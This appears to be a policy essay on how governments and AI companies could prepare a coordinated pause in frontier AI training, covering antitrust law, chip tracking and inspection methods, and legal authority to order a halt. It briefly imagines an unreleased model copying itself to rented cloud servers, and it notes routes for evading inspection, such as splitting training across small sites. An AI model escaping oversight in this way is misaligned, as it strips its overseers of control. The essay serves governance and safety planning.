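An older law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, might also help. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 for an agreement on medical supplies, which took effect on 17 August, about five months after the president declared a national emergency. It is uncertain whether the law would cover an agreement to hold AI models back.

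### Why regulators are suspicious

One of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep out competitors. Regulators think AI companies may be doing the same. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration used that term for the companies' request for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

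Felstead wants the law to make room for a pause but opposes a general exemption, agreeing that suspicion of agreements among rivals is well founded. The AI industry is already concentrated, and a pause that freezes the ranking would greatly benefit whoever is ahead. Most of the Chamber's contributors also rejected an exemption, though many of them wanted guidance. One feared that if safety could excuse reduced competition, companies would soon cite other social goals in the same way. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* recommends that the new guidelines contain no safe harbours. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over exemptions suggests.

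These objections are strong against letting companies coordinate on whatever they call safety, but weaker against a 60-day halt that the companies report to the government and that ends on a fixed date. A cartel normally profits by restricting supply for a long time, so a short halt would earn the companies little unless they kept renewing it or used it to settle who would lead. An early agreement could address both worries by making renewal depend on someone outside the companies.

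### What inspectors would have to check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) breaks verification into several tasks. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips, make sure that nobody moves them secretly, and establish that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. If the agreement relied on tests of a model's abilities, inspectors would also need to know that the tested model was the one the developer was using.

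Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for hidden data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the start. Existing chips are harder to find because there are millions of them. Secret data centres may be even harder to find because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites. For example, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each might do the work of one site with 100,000.

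Their estimates of how long it would take to design and introduce each method are:

| Method | What it would help to check | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| A register of chips, with inspectors who count them | Where the chips are | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images and tracking of leading researchers | Whether a country has a secret project | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Whether anyone has moved chips | Under 2 years |
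| Comparing chips' power use and other activity with that of approved work | Whether chips are training a model | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location by exchanging signals with known servers | Where the chips are | 2 to 4 years |
| A secure processor sealed in a box with an existing chip | What the chip is doing | 1 to 3 years |
| New AI chips with stronger security built in | Where the chips are and what they are doing | 2 to 5 years |

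They have low confidence in most of these figures, which assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Work since 2024 may have shortened some of the times, but only for methods that somebody has been developing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, September 2025) still described some mechanisms as not ready for use, particularly those that require hardware changes.

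Limiting the connections between groups of chips could work sooner, because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors might let 128 chips communicate freely but allow very little data in or out of the group. Groups of chips training a model together have to keep exchanging updates. A full set of updates for a model with a trillion adjustable numbers could be about two terabytes, while a thousand-word answer is a few kilobytes. A narrow connection would therefore let the chips answer questions but make training across groups very slow. But it might also rule out services that handle images or video, and developers could find ways to train with less communication.

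In an emergency, the parties could switch chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. This requires no new technology, but it would interrupt every service that depends on those chips, so it would suit a halt of a few days better than one of several months.

The long estimates apply mainly to governments that might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Scher and Thiergart expect domestic companies to have fewer ways to evade inspection and to be more likely to obey the law. Company employees can also report violations. The three American companies in the invented case could probably begin with outside evaluators inside each company and a shared register of chips, but a halt that included China would need much more.

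### How governments could lose the ability to stop AI

Preparation also has a deadline, because governments may lose the means to enforce a halt before they decide they want one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies 15 ways this could happen. Barnett bases his analysis on the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he also works.

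Some of the 15 concern hardware. If smugglers and ordinary buyers spread chips widely enough, or if more countries learn to make them, inspectors may never account for them all. Others weaken limits on training. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability each year, by estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. If a limit starts at a tenth of what a dangerous model currently requires, developers could build that model within the limit after about two years at the lower rate, or about seven months at the higher one.

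Politics could also make a halt harder. People may come to depend on AI, companies may lobby against restrictions, or the United States and China may go to war. Barnett thinks some political obstacles, such as a refusal to accept inspectors, can be reversed, but that training a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train such a model but only a few to run it. The weights of the leading openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during training. Nobody yet knows how a developer could prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Governments would therefore have to monitor small groups of chips as well as large ones indefinitely.

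Barnett counts a model that can automate AI research as dangerous in this sense, even if it could not cause a catastrophe itself. The leading company in the invented case already has such a model, so a halt would have to restrict how the company uses it.

Since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, Barnett recommends acting early. He wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring equipment, learn what the labs' models can do and talk to each other. But this reasoning would support acting early at almost any time, so much depends on how expensive and politically difficult each measure is. A register of chips is fairly cheap. Keeping chipmaking out of new countries is far more contentious, and China would hardly see it as neutral preparation for a joint halt. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that tighter export controls could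 speed up China's own chip production.

### Who could order a halt

A company can stop its own training, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. It is less clear who in the US government could order every frontier developer to stop. That year, the executive branch imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, according to Just Security. But export controls restrict who receives a technology, so a company can keep training a model it is barred from exporting.

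A president who went further without a clear law would risk losing in court. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to. An order that lasted eight weeks might be useful in a short AI emergency, but a lower court could suspend it sooner.

To work out who should act and with what authority, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that officials imagine an unreleased model has just copied itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can then ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult and which legal powers it would need to stop the model. They recommend first naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which contacts with labs, suppliers and allied regulators already work, both of which are inexpensive. Reporting laws in the European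 Union and California already require developers to disclose serious incidents, but the laws depend on somebody in government being able to act on the reports.

Putting an agency in charge would rarely be enough. When the team counted only measures that could change the outcome of a crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of its scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32 percent. These figures are rough because they come from the small pilot, but a lead agency would need the power to require a cloud company to shut down a model.

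### What can start without an agreed trigger

The preparations differ greatly in how long they take and in whether the parties must first agree on a trigger:

| Lead time | Preparation | Does it need an agreed trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Days | A company halts its own training | No |
| Days | Inspectors confirm that chips are off, if they already have access | No |
| Weeks or months | Governments name lead agencies and contacts | No |
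| Weeks or months | The Justice Department reviews a particular pause | Yes, at least a provisional one |
| Months | Governments register chips and begin inspections | No |
| One to two years | Congress protects companies that coordinate a delay | No |
| One to two years, perhaps longer | Congress requires a halt at a threshold | Yes |
| One to five years | Engineers develop and install secure monitoring hardware | No |
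| Many years | Developers secure model weights against the most capable states | No |

The estimates of how long it takes to pass laws are guesses based on the cybersecurity precedent, and the estimate for naming agencies assumes that the agencies don't fight over the job. A government could start most of this work now, even if it thinks every proposed threshold is wrong. The work would be useful for several kinds of agreement, since inspectors need to find chips whether the parties want to stop training or only slow it down.

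Starting early would also let the parties do the legal and verification work in parallel. Suppose a legal review takes four months and setting up inspections takes six. If both begin at once, the companies are ready in six months. If their lawyers forbid them to discuss inspections until the review is finished, they need ten. Lawyers could easily impose such a restriction. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter the copying of their models' abilities.

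The Justice Department cannot review or approve a pause until someone has drafted its terms. Companies could submit an off-the-shelf agreement with a provisional trigger before any emergency. They would then have time to revise it if the Department objected to the penalties or to how the pause would end.
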